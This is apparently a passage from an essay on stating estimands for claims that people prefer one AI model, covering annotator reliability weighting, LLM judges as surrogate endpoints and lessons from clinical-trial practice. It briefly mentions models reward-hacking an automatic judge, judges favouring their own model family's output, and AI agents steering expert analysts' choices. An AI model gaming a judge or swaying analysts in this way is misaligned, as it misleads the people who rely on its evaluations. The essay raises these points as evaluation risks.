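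The formula treats a lasting difference in taste in the same way. Suppose four fifths of annotators prefer brisk answers and one fifth always prefer warm ones, so the model gives the brisk answer an 80% chance. An annotator from the minority starts with a reliability of 0.9. If *p* stays fixed, successive updates reduce it to 0.69, 0.36 and 0.12. By then, training treats this person's choice of a warm answer as evidence for the brisk one. Cao and colleagues update reliability more gradually, and someone who disagrees only occasionally would be down-weighted less. But they describe the annotators who were down-weighted as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences", which fits people with a principled minority view as well as careless workers.

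Applying the method to MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 annotators, produced a version of Llama 3 8B that scored 41.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.7 after ordinary DPO. The score is a length-adjusted win rate against reference responses, as judged by a language model. The gain was similar with a second automatic judge.

Such a gain can occur without any response getting better. Suppose the judge prefers brisk answers to the reference 45% of the time and warm answers 25% of the time. A model that writes 80% brisk answers and 20% warm ones scores 41%. If training removes the warm answers, the score rises to 45%, and the minority who prefer warm answers never get one. A second judge with the same taste would confirm the improvement. The benchmark shows that the trained model suits the judges better, but the 227 annotators did not evaluate it. Asking the down-weighted annotators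 the same questions again would directly check whether they were careless or had different tastes. Careless ones would often contradict themselves, while those with different tastes would repeat their answers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a "latent true preference", but describes it as a statistical summary of conflicting answers rather than the one correct answer. The method estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to contested comparisons. When annotators are equally reliable and the scaling coefficient is 1, a 3–2 vote counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one. The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so a low score may be weak evidence of how reliable the person is.

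The method also classifies more comparisons as ties, which training then leaves out. On MultiPref, ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%. Leaving them out makes sense if annotators were guessing, but it also discards prompts on which two groups hold firm and opposite views. The trained model again did better on automatic benchmarks, but those can't show how often ties came from guessing and how often from opposing views.

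### What each role requires

Whether down-weighting dissent is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. The role affects the suitable summary as well as the choice of annotators, and evidence about a fact calls for a different summary from evidence about a community's views:

| Role | Whose judgment is the target | Who should annotate | Suitable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
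| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers' | People who predict it well | One label per comparison, checked against the designers' own |
| Evidence about a fact | Nobody's: the target is the fact | People with relevant knowledge | The best-supported answer, with more weight on reliable annotators |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community's | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | The share of people who hold each view |
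| Authority to decide | The public's | A random or representative sample | A decision rule that is defensible as fair, such as majority vote |

Giving less weight to less reliable annotators suits the first two rows, where there is a standard outside the annotators' own preferences. It distorts an estimate of a community's views, and it takes votes away from people who have the authority to decide.

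The objection that annotators may lack preferences is also weaker for the first two rows. An annotator applying a company's policy needs to understand it, and a doctor checking a dose needs to know the correct one, but neither needs a preference. Annotators may also answer inconsistently because they are confused about their role. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne thinks could leave them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's.

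Coyne considers it inconsistent to claim that annotators have authority while selecting them for agreement with the designers. A company that does this may appear to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping control of the result.

### Defining the target by a procedure

A developer can answer the objection by defining the variable without reference to a stored preference. The target is then the answer people would give under a stated procedure *c*:

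target = average, over people i, prompts x and response pairs (a, b), of P(person i chooses a over b, given x, under procedure c)

The procedure includes the wording of the question, the order of the responses, the answer options, what annotators know, and when and under what conditions they answer. Similarly, because blood pressure varies through the day, doctors measure it under fixed conditions, such as after five minutes' rest, and don't need to assume that there is one true value behind all the readings.

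This definition gives the target a value even when preferences are weak or absent. An annotator who would pick either response equally often contributes one half. If two wordings lead to different answers, they define two estimands, and a developer can report both or average over several wordings. The conditions include any distress the annotator is under, so results from exhausted contractors are not evidence about what rested people would choose. Forming an opinion during the procedure isn't necessarily a fault either, since a jury's decision counts even though jurors should not arrive with a verdict.

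Even with this definition, a developer still has to interpret the number. A 50–50 result could come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences or from a population that doesn't care, and only the first is a reason to offer different answers to different people. Asking annotators the same question more than once and including a "no preference" option would help distinguish the two cases. The result may also change under another procedure, yet developers train reward models on answers collected under one procedure and use those models to score responses that people will read in very different circumstances.

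The choice of procedure also needs a justification. Whoever chooses between "90% survival" and "10% mortality" partly decides the result, and no one can tell from the answers which wording was fairer. A precise estimand lets others see and challenge that choice.

### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even well-measured preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. People construct preferences from values such as honesty or health, so a developer who knows only how someone ranks options can't reliably predict what that person would endorse in a new situation.

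Sometimes a person's values do not yield a ranking. Tan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without considering them equal. A tie button would misrepresent this view. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country should decide the choice, but here it might not.

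Tan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They also point out that annotators usually judge a response by a standard for its kind, such as how well it follows instructions. This differs from judging what they want overall or what would be good for the user.

A developer could instead aim for the preferences people would have with more information and time to reflect. That helps when someone is mistaken about a fact. But people also change their values through experience or by choice, and may adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A later preference isn't necessarily better informed than an earlier one, so choosing when to ask people can favour one preference without any reason to think it better.

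Tan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on those standards. The standards would then be the goal, and preferences would be evidence about them. But people also disagree about standards, and may answer questions about them as inconsistently as they answer questions about their preferences. Anyone who claims that the public has agreed to a standard still has to specify who answered, what they were asked and how much agreement was enough.

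The two targets can still lead to different behaviour. Most users of the college-advice chatbot described earlier would vote to leave out the Pell Grant, but a standard for good advisers could require the chatbot to mention the grant to students who might qualify.

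## Binette and Reiter's proposal, and an estimand written out for a preference claim

A definition of "people prefer this" must be written down before other people can challenge it. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) proposed a format for such definitions, adapting ICH's guideline to tests of machine-learning models in general. They argue that too many evaluations end with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, without establishing what wider quantity the score estimates.

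### Four components and three reversed rankings

In Binette and Reiter's framework, an evaluator first states the purpose of the test and which models it covers, then defines the estimand by four components:

- *Scope*: the population of cases that the result is about.
- *Data acquisition and handling*: where the data come from, and what the evaluator does about missing or conflicting labels.
- *Metric*: what the evaluator measures for each case.
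- *Aggregation*: how the evaluator combines the measurements into one figure.

The models under test correspond to a trial's treatment condition, scope to its population, metric to its variable, and aggregation to its summary measure. Data handling takes the place of intercurrent events. This makes sense for a benchmark, because nothing like rescue medication happens between a question and its answer. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* (Zeng, 2026) argues that even in drug trials, intercurrent events matter only because they change the treatment, the variable or the population. A framework can therefore omit a separate line for them if the evaluator deals with them elsewhere. But in a month-long live test, where users leave or switch models, "data handling" is too vague a heading for the decision about how to handle those events.

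The substitution also blurs the line between estimand and estimator. ICH leaves missing data to the estimator, whereas Binette and Reiter include problems with the data in the estimand. Their example comes from Binette's earlier work on software that groups patents by inventor. Annotators started from the software's groupings and corrected the obvious errors, which biased the result in the software's favour. Binette and Reiter say the team should have defined the estimand as the difference between the software's groupings and a manually corrected version of them. That describes the number accurately, but it makes the question depend on the data, which ICH warns against. It would be safer to state the intended estimand first, then explain separately how the data fall short of it.

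Binette and Reiter support the framework with three "rank reversals", where a common method ranks the worse of two models first. The models are simple or old, but the examples are meant to show how the methods can fail.

Binette and Reiter's first example is predicting house values in California's 20,640 census block groups from random samples of 2,000. A linear regression had a typical error of about $200,000, compared with $74,000 for a decision tree. They compared the two models by cross-validation, which trains a model on all but one case, tests it on that case, and repeats this for every case. Cross-validation picked the worse model 75.3% of the time, even though its error estimates were almost exactly right on average. The linear model can predict values of minus several million dollars for a few block groups with extreme characteristics, and a sample that includes none of them doesn't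 reveal this problem.

In another example, two models sorted 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. The better model scored 0.87 on the full set and the weaker one 0.73. On benchmarks of ten people, the weaker model's average score rose to 0.90, and it outscored the better model 66% of the time. With fewer people, there are fewer chances to mistake one for another, so the small benchmarks overstated the score of the weaker model, which often made that mistake.

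The third example is closest to a preference claim. On a test of following formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and Mistral 7B on 80%. On hard questions, Llama succeeded on 36% and Mistral on 45%. Llama therefore has the higher average only if more than 53% of the questions are easy, so whoever assembles the benchmark can unintentionally decide which model scores higher. Binette and Reiter recommend specifying the distribution of requests or reporting several narrow results separately. They would also put the components of the estimand in the main report rather than in footnotes.

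### What later work has added

Later researchers have mostly refined the definition of scope. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second need wider error bars because the benchmark is only a sample of those questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

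*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes between a model's average performance if the whole target population used it and the performance it would have in a particular context. A company choosing a single model needs the first, and a developer building software that picks a model for each request needs the second. Tests that reuse stored responses estimate neither exactly, because they score one response the model happened to give.

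Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, present a similar checklist without using estimands. It includes the model's exact version, settings and tools, and who judges its output and under what instructions. Individual studies also use the statistical vocabulary. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, lists its estimands, population and exclusion rules in an appendix. These works all concern capabilities and accuracy, not preferences.

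### An estimand for an invented claim

Suppose a company wants to say: "Our regular users in Britain prefer version 2 of our assistant to version 1." According to *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024), trial statisticians write out an estimand either as a table or as a paragraph. In a table, the company's might be:

| Attribute | Definition |
|---|---|
| Treatment condition | Version 2 against version 1, each with the default settings, standing instructions and safety filters of the company's app |
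| Population: people | Adults in Britain who sent the assistant at least ten requests in September |
| Population: prompts | All the requests those people sent in September, with the conversation that led up to them |
| Population: response pairs | One new response from each version, shown side by side in random order |
| Variable | The answer of the person who wrote the request to "Which response would you rather have received?", given straight after reading both: 1 for version 2, ½ for a tie, 0 for version 1 |
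| Intercurrent events | A safety filter passes the request to another model: that model's response counts (treatment policy). A version gives no response within a minute: that version loses, or ties if both fail (composite). The person looks something up before choosing: the choice counts (treatment policy) |
| Summary measure | The average over each person's requests, then over people, with equal weight for each person |

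As a paragraph, it would read:

*Among adults in Britain who sent the assistant at least ten requests in September, on what average share of their own requests would they rather have received version 2's response than version 1's, judging straight after reading both? Ties count as half, a version that takes over a minute loses, and responses count even if a safety filter passed the request to another model or the person looked something up.*

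The table has no row for people who close the window without choosing, because the estimand still includes them even though their choices are missing from the data. Hernán and colleagues prefer to describe the ideal trial that would answer the question, including when follow-up starts and ends. ICH doesn't list timing as a separate attribute, so the table includes it under the variable.

Now suppose the true value is 54%. The next table changes one attribute at a time, using further invented facts.

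| Attribute changed | New definition | Invented fact | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment condition | Both versions get the same standing instructions | Version 2's instructions account for its whole lead | 50% |
| People | All British adults | Half are not regular users, and they would choose version 2 on 40% of their requests | 47% |
| Prompts | Specialist requests only | These are a fifth of each person's requests; version 2 gets 70% on them and 50% on the rest | 70% |
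| Response pairs | Only responses that differ noticeably | 40% of pairs are nearly identical, and choices between them split evenly | 56.7% |
| Variable | The choice people would make a week later | On 5% of requests, people switch from version 2 to version 1 | 49% |
| Intercurrent events | Preferences if every response had arrived in time | Version 2 was too slow on 5% of requests and version 1 never was | 56.8% |
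| Summary measure | Equal weight for each request | Heavy users are 20% of people but send 70% of requests; they choose version 2 42% of the time and others 57% | 46.5% |

Each value supports a different claim. With the changed summary measure, for example, the company would have to say that version 1 wins on the average request, although version 2 wins for the average user. It could calculate this result from the same people's choices by giving heavy users more weight. For a claim about all British adults, it would need new participants. Many of them would have sent no requests in September, so the company would also have to decide which prompts to give them.

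*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a survey of ways to measure what AI-generated answers mention, explains when a change to a study changes its estimand. If the researcher has already defined an outside population, a new sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not the estimand. If the researcher's own panel and weights define the population, changing the weights changes the estimand.

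### Recruitment, prompts and pre-registration

The company should draw its participants at random from the list of eligible users. If it drew requests at random from its logs and invited whoever had written them, heavy users would supply 70% of the comparisons instead of 20%, and the estimate would be about 46.5%. Some people will decline, and re-weighting can correct for this only if those who accept resemble those in their group who decline.

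Next, the company should draw ten requests at random from each person's September history. It needs permission to rerun them, and people may refuse for requests about their health or relationships. If they do, the results would describe only the less private requests, unless the company can study the rest another way.

The company might also collect extra specialist requests to study them separately. If they made up half the sample, the raw average would be 60%, which describes neither the average user's requests nor the specialist ones. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which studies how well software labels expressions of grievance, warns that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity". Giving specialist requests their true weight of one fifth brings the average back to 54%.

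Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. Here the plan would include the decisions in the two tables that the company has made or rejected, along with the number of participants, the subgroups and the analysis code. Without it, the company could calculate several of the values above and publish the best one.

Analysts who work with AI have a further reason to write the plan first. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which researchers gave AI agents random preferences about outcome measures, comparison methods, populations and weights. Expert analysts followed their agent's preference in 86% of choices. Fixing the estimand beforehand would leave less room for this, but it wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Zhang and Coston also cite work in which AI analysts reached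 different conclusions from the same data and the same prespecified estimand, so the plan should include the code as well.

### Error bars, subgroups and sensitivity analysis

Suppose 1,000 people judge ten pairs each, for 10,000 comparisons. If these were independent, the 95% margin of error near an even split would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 1.0 percentage point

But one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes short answers may choose the same version nearly every time. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if a person's choices are no more alike than those of strangers and 1 if each person always makes the same choice. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the result:

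design effect = 1 + (comparisons per person − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 10,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 10,000 / 2.8 ≈ 3,570 independent ones, and the margin is 1.6 points instead of 1.0. A result of 51.3% would look like a clear win with the 1.0-point margin but not with the correct one.

Asking the same people more questions reduces the margin less than recruiting more people. Twenty comparisons each would reduce it only to 1.5 points, and no number of comparisons from these 1,000 people could bring it below about 1.4. One comparison from each of 10,000 people would give a margin of 1.0. If many people judge the same prompts, their choices may also be correlated, and the analysis needs to allow for that.

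Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise whole schools or clinics. Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, reviewed 73 such trials and found that 21% had ignored the grouping in their analysis. In 63%, they could not tell whether the result was an average over individuals or over groups. For the assistant, each user is a group of requests, and the choice between these averages is the difference between 46.5% and 54%. Over half the trials used statistical models that can give wrong estimates of both averages if large groups differ from small ones, as heavy users differ from light users here.

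Each subgroup has its own estimand and needs its own margin of error. The 200 heavy users contribute 2,000 comparisons, which are about as informative as 714 independent ones. The resulting margin of 3.7 points is small enough to show that heavy users prefer version 1. The company should name its subgroups in advance and report them all, because if it tested twenty subgroups with no real preference, about one would appear to have a preference by chance.

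For its sensitivity analysis, the company could vary its assumption about missing answers. Suppose people gave no answer for 5% of pairs and the average over the rest was 54%. If every missing choice would have gone to version 1, the estimate would fall to 51.3%, and its margin of error would extend just below 50%. But version 2's lead would still exceed the margin of error if it would have won more than about one in fifteen of the missing choices. The company can therefore be fairly confident that missing answers didn't create the lead.

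### Automatic judges as surrogate endpoints

The company could save money by having a language model choose between the responses. The model's verdict would then be what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as tumour shrinkage may stand in for survival. Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, accept surrogates in a trial's main analysis only if researchers have validated them. They cite PI3K inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs that showed strong benefits on intermediate outcomes in several major trials, although later evidence suggested that the drugs might shorten patients' lives.

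An automatic judge can agree with people often and still rank two versions wrongly, so the agreement rate that developers often report isn't enough to defend it. Suppose people prefer version 2 in 48% of comparisons and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. If its errors are random, it will choose version 2 in 48.8% of comparisons and rank the versions correctly. But if version 2 writes longer answers and the judge errs only by choosing the longer answer, it will choose version 2 in 68% of comparisons and wrongly rank it first.

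Before replacing people with a judge, a developer should therefore show that the judge reproduces the differences people see between models, not only their individual choices. The evidence should cover many pairs of models, including closely matched pairs like the one being tested. It should also cover every group named in the claim, because a judge could match the average user while consistently getting older users' preferences wrong.

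The judge also has to stay accurate once developers train models to score well with it, since this training can lead to reward hacking, just as it does with a reward model. Validating the judge on earlier models gives little protection against this, so developers need to check it again on models trained against it. Carro and colleagues add that the judge should ideally come from a different family from the model under test, since models tend to favour their own output.

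Until a judge meets these conditions, the company can use it alongside people. In the example above, the judge could evaluate all 10,000 pairs while people evaluated a random 1,000 of them. On those 1,000, the judge would choose version 2 about 20 percentage points more often than people did, and subtracting this from the judge's 68% gives the correct 48%. If the comparisons were independent, the corrected figure would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, modestly smaller than the 3.1 points from the 1,000 human judgments alone. A judge that agreed with people more often would narrow the margin further.

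### The record in medicine

Medicine has had a formal estimand framework since 2019, but its record suggests that publishing a framework is not enough to get estimands stated. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021) found that none of 50 protocols published in October 2020 stated the estimand for the main outcome. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 255 trials published in 2020 in six leading journals. None stated every attribute of the estimand, and the reviewers could work out the estimand in only 46%. Many of these trials must have begun before the framework existed, so they are better evidence that trials leave estimands unclear than that the framework has failed.

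Cro and colleagues also show what readers can miss because of such omissions. In a trial comparing weekly with daily insulin, the estimated difference in HbA1c was 0.09 percentage points regardless of what patients took, but it would have been 0.18 if they had all kept to the treatment and taken nothing else. Of 24 trials in which some patients died, 19 in effect estimated what would have happened if nobody had died.

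Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used?*, searched 29,212 British applications for ethical approval. The number of protocols that defined an estimand rose from about 3 a year before the draft guideline to 23 in the year after the final version, but the share that defined it correctly hardly changed. In 43% of the 81 protocols reviewed, the investigators defined the population as the patients they would analyse instead of the patients the question was about, which is the danger in letting data handling define an estimand. At least 76 of the 81 trials had industry sponsors, which suggests that researchers adopt the framework mainly when regulators expect it. The applications end in 2020, so practice may have improved since. However, Bi and colleagues reviewed 73 trials published in late 2023 and early 2024, and none stated an estimand. Most of these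 trials tested behavioural or educational programmes, which drug regulators don't oversee.

Estimands were bringing companies and regulators closer together on what trials should measure, according to an industry survey (N = 369) presented in slides on the website of Britain's Medical Research Council. But respondents worried about longer planning, larger samples and more complicated documents. *Marking 2-Years of New Thinking in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Hefting and colleagues, 2022) describes the industry's first two years with the estimand framework.

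Fleming and colleagues, three of whom work at the FDA, credit the guideline with making researchers match their methods to their questions, but they complain that many trials now cite it to justify weak analyses. They object to using hypothetical, while-on-treatment and principal stratum strategies in a trial's main analysis, because these often exclude data based on what happened after patients were randomly assigned, and the groups may then no longer be comparable.

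They imagine a drug whose only effect is to harm frail patients, who make up a quarter of the total and promptly stop taking it. If investigators compare only patients still on treatment, the drug group is mostly vigorous patients while the control group includes both frail and vigorous ones, so a harmful drug can look beneficial. The live test of models X and Y could mislead in the same way if the company compared only the users who stayed.

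Fleming and colleagues prefer to follow every participant, count whatever happens after treatment starts, and include serious events such as death in the outcome. They would not usually count stopping a drug as a failure, because patients may still benefit from it after stopping. A live test that counts every switch to a rival as a failure has a similar weakness, since a product can keep its users without helping them more. Fleming and colleagues allow exceptions for events unrelated to treatment, such as the war in Ukraine. A reasonable parallel would be a network failure that affected both versions of an assistant equally. Their criticism applies much more to live tests than to side-by-side comparisons, where people have little opportunity to leave.

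Even specialists find parts of the guideline unclear. In December 2025, an industry working group sent ICH questions based on more than five years of using the guideline. The group asked whether a mishandled blood sample is an intercurrent event or missing data, and whether investigators should list events because they are common or because they matter. It pointed out that the guideline describes an event under the treatment policy strategy both as irrelevant and as part of the treatment. Statisticians also disagreed about what counts as a supplementary analysis. The group reported that clinicians often leave estimands to statisticians, although choosing the question requires medical knowledge.

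AI developers can expect similar trouble. A statistician can point out that weighting by person and weighting by request give different results, but the people responsible for the product have to decide which weighting matters. A worked example for each common type of claim would probably help them more than a list of definitions.

### Objections

Recruiting a random sample of users costs much more than hiring online workers, but a company can state an estimand without recruiting one. A company with a small budget can make a narrower claim, such as "online workers preferred version 2 on prompts that our staff wrote". Writing the definition takes little extra work, because developers already have to choose annotators, instructions, checks and a way of combining judgments. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none.

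A clear target can also prevent serious mistakes. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write code that predicts what would happen if nobody intervened, such as the risk to a child whose case an agency does not investigate. The historical records included children whom the agency had helped, so predicting the recorded outcomes would understate the risk for some children. Without guidance, six models never did this correctly in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, and five newer models did so in only 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses were correct. The newer models needed only a simple description of how past decisions had affected the records.

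A detailed table can make a poor measurement look rigorous, for instance when many annotators had no settled preference. Fleming and colleagues make a related point about trials: a well-defined and reliably estimated quantity can still mislead patients if it isn't the one that matters to them. But leaving the definition vague doesn't improve the measurement, and it makes the faults harder to find.

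The framework could make it easier to choose an estimand after seeing the results, because it gives respectable names to many different analyses. The invented claim produced values from 46.5% to 70%, and a company could defend any of them as the answer to some question. Pre-registration is the main protection, but it doesn't settle every dispute. According to the working group's letter to ICH, regulators have sometimes requested new estimands after a trial and given them priority over the agreed ones. A later question can be legitimate, because a regulator or customer may need to know something the company didn't ask. The report should label such results as later additions and present them beside the original result.

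One objection is that stating an estimand is a needless burden in early development, because a team that tests dozens of small changes a week can't write a protocol for each. Drug companies raised a similar concern about the draft guideline, and RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported a comment that the guideline's benefits might not outweigh the extra work. But Boehringer's head of regulatory affairs wanted the framework to be mandatory for all trials and complained that the draft neglected early ones. Binette and Reiter give a reason to state estimands early, because a reversed ranking at that stage can lead a team to discard a useful feature and build later work on that mistake.

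A team could write one estimand for its routine tests and reuse it, noting only what changes. It would need to write a full definition when it makes a public claim from a result or uses the result to help decide whether to launch a model, as happened with the A/B test of GPT-4o.
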